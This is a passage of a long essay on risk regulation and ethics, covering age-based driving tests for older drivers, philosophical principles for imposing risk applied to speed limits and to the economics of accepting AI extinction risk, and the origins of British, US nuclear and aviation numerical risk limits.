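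Haruhiko Inada, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues used police records up to 2019 to estimate the effect of the 2017 change. Drivers aged 75 and over had 3,670 fewer collisions than expected from earlier trends, but 959 more older people were injured while walking or cycling, according to The Hospitalist. That is about one extra injury for every four collisions prevented, though this ratio doesn't give the net effect because collisions vary in how many people they hurt, if any. The range for extra injuries is also very wide, from 24 to 1,834.

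Removing drivers with dementia can account for only a few of the prevented collisions. In the first six months, 674 people lost their licences, while the authorities let nearly 30,000 others flagged by the test keep driving. In Streetsblog's *Cognitive screenings for aging drivers cut some crashes* (2023), Inada said the benefit came mostly from having fewer older people behind the wheel. Collisions fell only among men, and the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* attributes this to men giving up their licences. If so, the policy worked largely by discouraging people, including many safe drivers, from driving.

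### Where testing lost

Three US states required road tests for older drivers in the 1990s. One dropped its test before 2006, and New Hampshire repealed its test for drivers of 75 and over in 2011. Supporters of the repeal argued mainly that the test discriminated by age. New Hampshire's House of Representatives was a sympathetic audience because many of its 400 members, who earn $100 a year, are retired. The best evidence on the test came in 2016, when the insurance industry's Highway Loss Data Institute reported that the test had not reduced claims.

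In August 2025, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law raising the age at which Illinois drivers must take a road test from 79 to 87. Illinois was then the only state with a road test based on age alone, and it had already raised the age from 75 to 79 during the pandemic. Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, whose office issues licences, pushed for the change with the support of AARP, the main lobby for older Americans. The law passed with wide support from both parties. Drivers aged 79 and over must still renew in person and take a vision test. The law also lets close relatives report a driver whose medical condition worries them.

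Supporters of the bill cited crash statistics, which showed about 25 crashes per 1,000 drivers aged 75 and over in 2023, fewer than in any younger group. The statistics helped their case, but they were weaker evidence than they looked because older people drive less. They also could not show what would happen without the test, because the drivers counted were those left after decades of compulsory tests. The Highway Loss Data Institute's 2016 research had found that people aged 75 and over in Illinois made fewer claims than those in neighbouring states and that fewer of them had insurance, which suggests that some had stopped driving because of the test.

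Evidence had more influence in New Zealand. According to Keall and Woodbury, the government ended the general road test partly because research showed that older drivers' crash rate per licence was not unusually high. Drivers still need a medical certificate at 75, at 80 and every two years after that, and a doctor can send them for a road test. Denmark abolished its compulsory medical certificate for older drivers in 2017, five years after Siren and Meng's study. The pensioners' organisation Ældre Sagen had also campaigned for abolition, so it is hard to say whether the study or the campaign mattered more.

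The European Union came close to introducing compulsory medical checks. In March 2023 the European Commission proposed to limit licences to five years for drivers of 70 and over. Karima Delli, the French Green who led the European Parliament's work on the law, wanted drivers of all ages to have medical checks, more often as they got older. Germany's transport minister, Volker Wissing, and the German motoring club ADAC opposed the checks. In February 2024 the Parliament voted by 339 to 240 for a position that did not include compulsory checks.

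The final directive, which the EU adopted in October 2025, requires a medical check in principle but lets countries replace it with a self-assessment form for car drivers. Countries may also shorten the validity of licences for drivers aged 65 and over. Research supported the opponents of age-based rules. Siren and Haustein's review, *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, had found no evidence that the benefits of age-based screening outweighed its disadvantages. But Delli's proposal covered young drivers too, and much of the opposition was to bureaucracy and loss of freedom in general.

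### Where deaths changed the rules

On 19 April 2019 an 87-year-old retired senior official, Kozo Iizuka, pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and drove through a crossing in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district. He killed a 31-year-old woman, Mana Matsunaga, and her three-year-old daughter, Riko. Matsunaga's husband campaigned for safer roads and collected about 390,000 signatures calling for Iizuka to be severely punished. About 600,000 people in Japan, a record, gave up their licences in 2019. In 2020 the Japanese parliament passed a law requiring a road test at renewal for drivers aged 75 and over who had committed certain offences in the previous three years. It took effect in May 2022.

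Japan had been tightening its rules since 1998, so the Ikebukuro crash probably hastened a change that was already likely. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* (Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the National Police Agency strengthened the rules because of older drivers' declining abilities and in response to high-profile crashes. In a 2019 police survey, 80% of 2,000 respondents wanted further revision.

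Ichikawa and colleagues checked whether newspapers had encouraged this view by reporting too many of older drivers' crashes, and found that overall they had not. The country's best-selling paper, *Yomiuri Shimbun*, covered 31% of fatal crashes caused by drivers aged 70 and over between 2016 and 2020, and 35% of those caused by drivers aged 30 to 69. But it covered 61% of the crashes in which an older driver killed a child (14 of 23), against 43% for middle-aged drivers. For fatal crashes in which the driver hit no one and nothing else, it covered 29% of older drivers' cases and 65% of middle-aged drivers'. The paper was therefore more likely to report the rare crashes in which older drivers killed children than the many in which they killed only themselves.

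Japan made it compulsory in 2008 for older drivers to display a sign on their cars, then reversed the decision a year later after strong opposition, according to *Association Between Older Drivers' Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan*. Older drivers noticed the burden of the sign every day, whereas most people expect to pass a test, so opposition to a test is harder to organise.

Britain's proposals also followed particular deaths. British drivers renew their licences at 70 and every three years afterwards by declaring themselves fit to drive, and nobody checks their eyesight. In April 2025 James Adeley, the senior coroner for Lancashire, held inquests into four people killed by drivers with failing sight and called the licensing system the laxest in Europe. In January 2026 the government proposed compulsory eyesight tests for drivers over 70 in its road safety strategy and opened a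 consultation. It also said it was considering cognitive tests.

The government pointed out that about a quarter of the car drivers killed in 2024 were 70 or over. That figure mostly reflects frailty, which an eye test can't change. Tefft's results give the proposal some support, because a vision test seemed to help where people could renew without appearing in person, as they can in Britain. But the benefit appeared only from age 85, and Hamann and colleagues mention a Utah study that found no reduction in injuries or deaths after the state required vision tests from age 65. The case for a cognitive test is weaker, given what happened to pedestrians and cyclists in Denmark and Japan.

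### Age as a stand-in for ability

An age limit treats safe and unsafe drivers alike. In New Zealand, about 95% of people who took the test for older drivers eventually passed, often after considerable stress. Matthew Rizzo, a neurologist who led the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guidelines on dementia and driving, told The Hospitalist that failing cognition and eyesight strongly affected crashes, while age itself had weak and inconsistent effects. American courts give older drivers little help against age limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could force police officers to retire at 50 as long as the rule had a rational basis.

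Crash statistics alone can't justify an age rule. Men of 20 to 24 die on American roads at three times the rate of women the same age, and no state requires extra tests for young men. Defenders of age rules can answer that everyone who lives long enough reaches 80, so a test at that age treats people equally over their whole lives, which a rule for men would not. The law already restricts 16-year-olds because of their average risk, but those restrictions end after a year or two, while an 85-year-old who loses a licence rarely gets it back.

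Losing a licence also does harm that doesn't appear in crash records. Keall and Woodbury cite a six-year US study in which giving up driving was the strongest predictor of depression among older people, after adjusting for health and social background. Some of the causation is probably reversed, since people often stop driving because they are becoming ill. The loss is greatest where there is no bus service, and legislators are also most likely to hear about it there.

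The best argument for testing is the safety of other people, since a pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a driver who can't see, but the size of the danger also matters. Cox estimates that about 35 million Americans aged 70 and over had driver's licenses in 2023. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, the deaths of 1,582 outsiders in 2024 cost about $640 for each of these drivers. Being able to drive is worth far more than $640 a year to most people, so a ban at 70 would fail a cost-benefit test even if nobody was injured while walking instead. A ban on one driver with severe dementia could easily pass.

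That is a reason to assess individuals, but doing so has proved difficult. Laws that require doctors to report unfit patients had no detectable effect in Tefft's study. Restricted licences, which may allow driving only by day or close to home, look more promising. Transport for NSW, the New South Wales transport agency, found that drivers of 85 and over with such licences had an 18% lower crash rate than those with full ones. That may be only because they drove less, but many kept some independence. Japan's 2022 road test is another compromise, because it applies only to drivers of 75 and over who have recently broken a traffic rule.

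### Deaths accepted from older drivers and from faster roads

If drivers aged 70 and over killed people outside their own vehicles at the same rate per mile as drivers aged 30 to 69, about 500 fewer people would die each year in the United States. Farmer estimates that higher speed limits caused about 1,900 deaths in 2017, including roughly 700 on interstates and freeways. Americans therefore seem to tolerate more deaths from higher speed limits than from the extra danger older drivers pose to others.

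The difference is larger for the decisions legislators actually made. Suppose a road test prevents 6.5% of the deaths in crashes involving drivers of 80 and over, as the New Zealand figures suggest. Those drivers account for about 37% of fatal crash involvements among drivers of 70 and over, so testing all of them would prevent about 130 deaths a year nationwide. About five of those would be in Illinois, mostly the drivers themselves, before subtracting any who would die on foot instead. The new law probably adds fewer deaths than that, since drivers of 87 and over still take the test. Iowa, with a quarter of Illinois's population, accepted about seven more deaths a year from its higher speed limit.

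## Ethical analysis of imposed risk

Nobody asked Iowa's legislators to justify the deaths they accepted, but ethical analysis would require a justification. Philosophers and economists have developed four main principles for deciding when one person may put another at risk. These principles conflict on ordinary speed limits, and they conflict more when the risk is human extinction.

### A speed limit as a test case

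Suppose a state has 1.25 million residents, of whom a million drive. A higher speed limit would save each driver 15 hours a year and kill ten more people a year, eight drivers and two people who never drive. Everyone's yearly risk of death would rise by 1 in 125,000, but only the drivers would save time. At $20 an hour, each driver's saved time is worth $300 a year. At the federal VSL of $14.2 million, each resident's extra risk is valued at about $114 a year.

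### Adding up expected welfare

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most welfare in total. When they don't know how an act will turn out, they usually multiply the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, which gives the act's expected welfare. Cost-benefit analysis does a similar sum in money. For the test case, the argument runs:

1. An act is permissible if no alternative has greater expected welfare.
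2. The higher limit saves time worth $300 million a year and causes deaths that cost $142 million, so it has greater expected welfare than the old limit.
3. Therefore the state may raise the limit.

If each driver saved only seven hours, the time would be worth $140 million and the state should leave the limit alone. Ten pedestrian deaths count the same as ten driver deaths.

Critics object to this indifference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out, the principle favors a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty people over a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one, because the expected toll is half as large. Many people would take extra care to avoid the larger disaster. The principle also favors giving one person a 90% chance of death over giving each of 100 people a 1% chance, since 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. A utilitarian can correctly reply that taking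 extra care to avoid disasters, or spreading risk more fairly, leads to more deaths on average, but this won't persuade the person facing the 90% chance.

### Rights against being put at risk

Someone who thinks the two non-drivers have a complaint of their own may appeal to rights:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. If people have a right that others not cause a harm, they also have a right that others not make that harm any more likely.
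3. The higher limit makes it more likely that each resident will die in a crash.
4. Therefore raising the limit violates the residents' rights.

Premise 2 is too broad because it would also rule out the old limit, which puts people at risk too, and driving at any speed in a town where other people live. In their survey of the debate, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the problem of paralysis.

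The obvious fix is to ignore very small risks, but it is hard to say how small. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, says most people think it wrong to drive with a 1-in-10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who based his politics on individual rights, asked in 1974 where the line between them could be drawn. The rights tradition counts even stealing a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum size of harm, and Nozick saw no credible basis for a minimum probability either. Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, considered a right against only high risks, which leaves open how high a risk must be.

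Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on whose act is assessed. The state's decision adds 1 in 125,000 to each resident's risk. Each driver who speeds up causes, on average, one hundred-thousandth of a death a year, spread over 1.25 million people, and so adds only about 1 in 125 billion to any one resident's risk. A cut-off of 1 in a billion would therefore allow each driver to go faster but forbid the state to permit it.

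Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds difficulties with this repair and with another, which lets people override the right if they compensate those they endanger. One difficulty with compensation is that nobody can compensate the ten people who die in the test case.

### Cars that cannot speed

A narrower argument avoids paralysis because it covers only risks that the law already forbids. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Need for speed?*, argue that the state ought to regulate a product's design when four conditions hold:

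1. Regulation would greatly reduce the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm by making them obey the law.
2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. People could still use the product in every significant lawful way.
4. No other feasible measure would prevent the harm more efficiently.

They argue that cars meet all four conditions, so the law should ban ordinary cars that can exceed the speed limit. They would require a device that detects the local limit and cuts engine power when the car reaches it, with exceptions for vehicles such as ambulances. Capping every car at the motorway limit would be simpler, but a car capped at 130 km/h could still do 100 in a town. They cite trials suggesting that such devices would cut fatal crashes by 25% to 50%, which could save 7,500 to 15,000 lives a year in the European Union. Since 2024 the EU has required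 new cars to have a version of this device, but drivers can ignore it, so it prevents far fewer crashes.

Some law-abiding people may simply like owning a fast car. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen answer this objection by imagining an assault rifle that will not fire at innocent people. If such a rifle were cheap, they say, the state should ban ordinary assault rifles, even though some of their owners would never misuse them.

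I find the argument persuasive as long as the limits are right, but it takes them as given. Drivers who could no longer speed would probably press legislatures for higher limits, and some of the predicted savings in lives would disappear.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, known as contractualism, people compare burdens one person at a time, so a million small savings cannot add up to outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about when to measure the burden of a risk:

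1. The state may adopt a rule only if nobody can reasonably reject it.
2. A person can reasonably reject a rule that burdens them more than some alternative would burden anyone else.
3. Judged before anyone knows who will be hurt (*ex ante*), each person's burden is the harm multiplied by their chance of suffering it. Judged by the result to expect (*ex post*), it is the full harm to whoever suffers it.
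4. *Ex ante*, a non-driver loses $114 under the higher limit, while a driver loses $186 under the old one ($300 of time less $114 of risk), so the state may raise the limit. *Ex post*, someone loses their life so that others can save 15 hours, so it may not.

The dollar figures are only a rough measure of burdens, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on them.

Scanlon originally reasoned *ex post*. That version of his view could rule out almost everything, including air travel, because parts sometimes fall off planes and injure people below. Its verdict also depends on how many people a decision covers. A town of 1,250 people that raised its limit would expect one extra death a century, which would not be foreseeable in any given year. A thousand such towns acting together would expect ten deaths a year and could not go ahead, although each person's risk would be the same.

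Frick (2015) defended the *ex ante* version in *Contractualism and social risk*. James (2012) worried in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that it might amount to cost-benefit analysis under another name. The two methods give different results when a few people bear most of the danger. Suppose there were only 25,000 non-drivers and two of them still died each year. Each would face a risk of 1 in 12,500, valued at about $1,136. That far exceeds what any driver gains, so *ex ante* contractualism would forbid the change, while the cost-benefit total would barely change.

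A different weakness of the *ex ante* version is that its verdict can change when the victims are identified. If the state knew which two non-drivers would die, their burden would be certain death and the rule would become impermissible, even though the number of deaths would be the same. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that societies pay far more to rescue known people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent deaths among people they can't identify, and doubts that this is easy to defend. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they face.

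Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, supports the objection with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. The chance was one in a million, and full compensation would cost $500,000. Before anyone is hurt, a promise to pay any victim $500,000 is worth the same to each person at risk as fifty cents in cash. An *ex ante* contractualist therefore has no reason to insist on the promise and could accept giving Jeb fifty cents and nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous. If victims do receive full compensation, even the *ex post* version can allow flying. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who takes the *ex ante* side, would also require airlines to take due care and compensate victims. Compensation can therefore justify risks of injury, but it does not help people who are killed in road accidents.

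### Fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson, who also defended Sweden's goal of zero road deaths, keeps the right against risk but lets a fair exchange override it. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, sets out the principle, which applies to the test case like this:

1. Everyone has a right that others not put them at risk, unless something overrides it.
2. A risk overrides the right if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
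3. Drivers put each other at similar risk and all save time, but non-drivers bear the risk and save none.
4. Therefore the state may raise the limit only if non-drivers get something in return.

The state could afford to compensate non-drivers. Their risk costs them about $28 million a year in total, or $28 per driver, and each driver gains $186. The money could pay for pavements, crossings and buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system can be required to make up for inequalities due to illness and disability, which matters because many people don't drive for those reasons.

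The weak point is the word "system", which could mean the whole road network. Non-drivers already benefit from other people's driving, through deliveries and ambulances, so an official could say that the network works to their advantage and that this change need not benefit them further. Judging each change separately protects non-drivers better, but it could block many small improvements whose benefits and risks even out over time.

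Changing the facts of the test case shows what each principle responds to. A strict right forbids every version.

| Change to the test case | Expected welfare | Contractualism, *ex ante* | Contractualism, *ex post* | Fair exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 hours saved per driver) | Allow | Allow | Forbid | Allow if non-drivers get something in return |
| 10 hours saved | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow if non-drivers get something in return |
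| 5 hours saved | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| 15 hours saved, all ten dead are drivers | Allow | Allow | Forbid | Allow |

At ten hours, a driver gains $86 after allowing for the added risk and a non-driver loses $114, but the drivers' total gain is still larger than the non-drivers' total loss. At five hours, the drivers lose too.

### Gambling with extinction

Some AI researchers fear that a system smarter than people could kill everyone, while others expect such systems to make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied expected welfare to this gamble. In the simplest version, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

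A planner who wants to maximise expected welfare keeps using AI as long as a year's growth is worth more than the lives it endangers. Let $g$ be the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction and $v$ the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner continues while

$$\delta \times v < g$$

An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so $v$ starts at roughly 6. The planner starts because 1% times 6 is 6%, which is less than the 10% growth. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and $v$ rises. The planner stops when $v$ reaches 10.

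How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists write it as $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With $\gamma = 2$, welfare has a ceiling. If $c$ is consumption relative to today's, the two cases work out as follows:

$$\gamma = 1: \quad 6 + \ln c = 10, \quad c \approx 55, \quad 40 \text{ years of AI}, \quad 1 - e^{-0.40} \approx 33\% \text{ risk}$$

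$$\gamma = 2: \quad 7c - 1 = 10, \quad c \approx 1.57, \quad 4.5 \text{ years of AI}, \quad 1 - e^{-0.045} \approx 4\% \text{ risk}$$

The same planner accepts either a one-in-three chance of extinction or a 4% chance, depending on the number used for how much people enjoy being rich. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts in either case, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%. No one can currently measure the risk from future AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

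With $\gamma = 2$, life today scores 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7, so even infinite wealth could raise the score by only a sixth, whereas the gains from longer lives have no such limit. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-off risk and asks how large it could be before the planner refuses AI. In one case AI brings infinite wealth, and in another it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also varies discounting, which gives welfare less weight the later it occurs.

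| Curvature ($\gamma$) | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives | Infinite wealth, less discounting | Infinite wealth, longer lives, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 1% | 91% |

Caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious if AI only brings wealth, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. If AI also lengthens lives, the effect reverses, because every future generation would live longer. The 91% figures assume that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of at most 50%.

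These results also have a weakness that critics of expected welfare find in its treatment of smaller disasters. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and building that view into the model would lower all the figures.

### How much a year of life is worth

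Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first released in 2025. P(doom) means the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, usually extinction. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% growth after AI takes over the economy's decisions, and discount the future at 3% a year. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With a curvature of 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

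Much of the gap between the two papers comes from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero, the same as death, at a minimum level of consumption. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. People that far above it are already close to the ceiling on welfare, so they have little to gain from AI and everything to lose. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value into their scenario changes the answer dramatically:

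| Curvature | Highest risk accepted, Growiec and Prettner | Same scenario, with a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Jones's value is closer to what people's choices about small risks suggest, so I trust the right-hand column more. But those choices involve risks of perhaps 1 in 10,000 to one person, and may be weak evidence of how people would value everyone's survival.

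The effect of discounting also depends on the curvature. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the accepted risk from 45% to 88% at a curvature of 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% at a curvature of 1.5. With a 3% rate and a curvature of 1.5, a planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of extinction now would accept guaranteed extinction 196 years after the AI takeover, because everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight. Anyone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive today should reject that result.

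Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even at a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With 30% growth, consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years, which makes the sacrifice less extreme than it sounds.

### Who takes the gamble

In both models, a single planner chooses for everyone, while under the other three principles the choice is judged from each person's point of view. Everyone bears the same risk of extinction, but some people stand to gain more than others. By Jones's formula with $\gamma = 2$, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%, so no level of risk would suit both. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies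 will probably make the decision, and that they will be unusually willing to gamble.

A strict right against risk would forbid the gamble, as it forbids driving. *Ex post* contractualism is strict about road risks but less clear about the gamble. In Endörfer's version, people may reject a rule because of the full harm only if that harm is foreseeable, meaning that someone will almost certainly suffer it. Ten road deaths a year pass that test, but a 4% chance that eight billion people die does not, which seems a serious defect in the test. Fair exchange is clearer, since it forbids those who profit from AI to endanger everyone else unless everyone else gets a fair share of the gains.

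### What the principles rule out

Ethics does not supply a single number for acceptable risk. Plausible-looking assumptions produce acceptable extinction risks from 0.001% to more than 90%, and the same speed limit can be both permissible and wrong. Better evidence could settle some of the questions, such as how much AI would lengthen lives, but no measurement can show whether small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a death.

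The principles still rule out many risks. All of them rule out a higher speed limit that saves each driver five hours. Jones's planner, with a curvature of 2 and no gain in lifespan, refuses any extinction risk above 7%, even for infinite wealth. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk at roughly 10% to 25%. Someone who accepts a risk that high has to argue that extra wealth stays valuable almost without limit, or that AI will greatly lengthen lives.

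Even that argument fails if the danger is avoidable. Jones points out that it may be best to delay using AI until further work can no longer lower the risk. Contractualists reach a similar conclusion, because people can reasonably reject a risk when a smaller one would bring the same benefit. If two years of safety work would cut a 10% chance of extinction to 5%, accepting the 10% risk to save two years is very hard to defend on any of the four principles.

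## Where numerical risk limits came from

Ethics gives no single number for acceptable risk, but some regulators have had to choose one. The best-known examples are Britain's limits for industrial hazards, the US safety goals for nuclear plants, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and the one-in-a-million cancer risk in American food and environmental rules. Most of these numbers came from comparisons with risks people already ran, and officials then adjusted them to what industry could achieve or laboratories could measure. Only aviation's came from something like a calculation, and one of its inputs was a guess. Some researchers now propose copying such numbers for AI.

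### Britain after Sizewell

A public inquiry into a plan to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, opened in January 1983 and, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, ended in March 1985. Frank Layfield, the planning lawyer in charge, recommended building the reactor, according to The Scientist's *Panel Backs New British Reactor*. He also found that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety, and asked HSE, the safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the government presented as a contribution to public discussion, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. HSE revised it in 1992, after an inquiry into another reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

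HSE first set a limit for workers. In the most dangerous jobs that large numbers of people did, such as coalface mining, roofing and offshore oil work, about 1 in 1,000 died each year, and HSE took that as the most that any large group of workers should face. It reasoned that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year, and noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in a million a year as the level below which a risk needs no further attention. That is about the risk of electrocution at home, which people know about but don't change their behavior to avoid.

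This is a simpler form of Starr's method and shares its weakness, since people may put up with a risk they would rather see reduced. The comparison is also out of date, because Britain had over 5,000 road deaths a year when HSE wrote the paper and has about 1,600 now, or roughly one for every 42,000 people. A limit based on today's road death rate would be about four times as strict.

Part of the framework came from negotiation. Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry. HSE also declined to adopt Barnes's average limit of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers as a regulatory standard, because an operator could lower the average by counting more people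 who faced little danger.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE relied on precedent. At the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the estimated chance of a major accident to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had allowed a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a tide would overtop it. HSE concluded that society would tolerate at most a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a major disaster, and would want 1 in 5,000 if possible. Both figures came from earlier decisions by engineers and officials, so they are weak evidence of what the public wanted.

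The 2001 version, which covered other industries too, drew over 150 responses in draft, and HSE described most of the comments as favourable.

### Gross disproportion, worked through

Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, an operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British courts had given that phrase a meaning long before HSE put numbers around it. In 1949 the Court of Appeal heard a case about a miner who had died when a roadway collapsed, and held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views kept by Britain's pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. An operator may refuse a measure if

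$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

The factor is above 1 and rises with the risk. HSE's evidence to the Sizewell inquiry suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Suppose 200 people live near a plant and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new shutdown system would cut that to 1 in 50,000 and cost £1 million over the plant's remaining 40 years. In 1992 the government valued preventing a road death at £660,000. Ignoring discounting, the system prevents 0.24 deaths:

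$$200 \times \left(\frac{1}{20{,}000} - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right) \times 40 = 0.24$$

$$0.24 \times £660{,}000 \approx £158{,}000 \qquad \frac{£1{,}000{,}000}{£158{,}000} \approx 6.3$$

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs over six times what it is worth. Under ALARP, whether the operator must install it depends on the disproportion factor. The operator would have to pay for the system at a factor near 10 but could refuse at a factor of 2. An inspector could argue for the higher factor because the risk is closer to the upper limit than to the lower one.

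Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have major accidents, an operator must reduce the risk to neighbours "almost irrespective of cost" if it is above 1 in 10,000.

The courts have never fixed the factor. HSE wrote in 1992 that neither it nor industry had asked them to, because both disliked regulating by arbitrary numbers. It expected most decisions to be easy, because there is usually a point where further safety suddenly becomes much more expensive. The £660,000 was based on a value of £500,000 that the Department of Transport set in 1987. The department chose the very bottom of the range that research suggested so as not to depart too far from a figure that people already accepted. HSE treated the value as a minimum.

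### The 0.1% rule

Congress told American nuclear regulators in 1954 to provide "adequate protection" for the public and left them to decide what that meant. For two decades they had no way to estimate how likely a serious accident was, so they assumed certain accidents would happen and required plants to withstand them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 offered the first method for estimating the probability of serious accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the president's commission on the accident told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety philosophy more clearly.

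The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, proposed a trial set of numerical risk limits in 1980. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains the reasoning. Pollution from a coal plant was expected to kill 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a large plant's output in a year. The committee therefore proposed at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power, with a goal of under 2. It also gave extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000.

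The nuclear industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, suggested keeping the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that limit, the whole industry would have an accident as bad as Three Mile Island about once in several decades. Chauncey Starr, by then at the industry's research institute, argued that plant owners would often need more safety to protect their investment than the public demanded. He proposed limiting each person's risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, equal to the ordinary risks of daily life.

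The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published its own proposal in 1982. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying soon after an accident of any kind, or to their risk of dying of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the rule allowed

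$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} \qquad 0.001 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}$$

The 0.1% has no derivation. The NRC explained that the figure was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Because the goal is a share of other risks, it loosens when more people die in other ways. Drug overdoses have pushed up accidental deaths in the United States since the 1990s, so the goal, taken literally, would allow reactors to be more dangerous.

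Before issuing its final statement in August 1986, the NRC also dropped a requirement to keep societal risk as low as reasonably achievable. It dropped a guideline that valued each person-rem of radiation avoided (a measure of the total dose to a population) at $1,000, ten times what the industry had suggested. It also removed the core-melt limit of 1 in 10,000 from the formal objectives, although the advisory committee, the industry and the NRC itself had all proposed that limit. The NRC made the goals stricter in one way, by averaging the cancer risk over everyone within 10 miles instead of the 50 it had planned, which removed many people with little exposure from the average.

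### One in a billion

Airliner rules require any failure that would be catastrophic to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains how they reached that figure. Past accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures in aircraft systems, such as controls or electrics, caused roughly 10% of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause one accident per 10 million hours. To divide that allowance among individual failures, the regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 that could be catastrophic:

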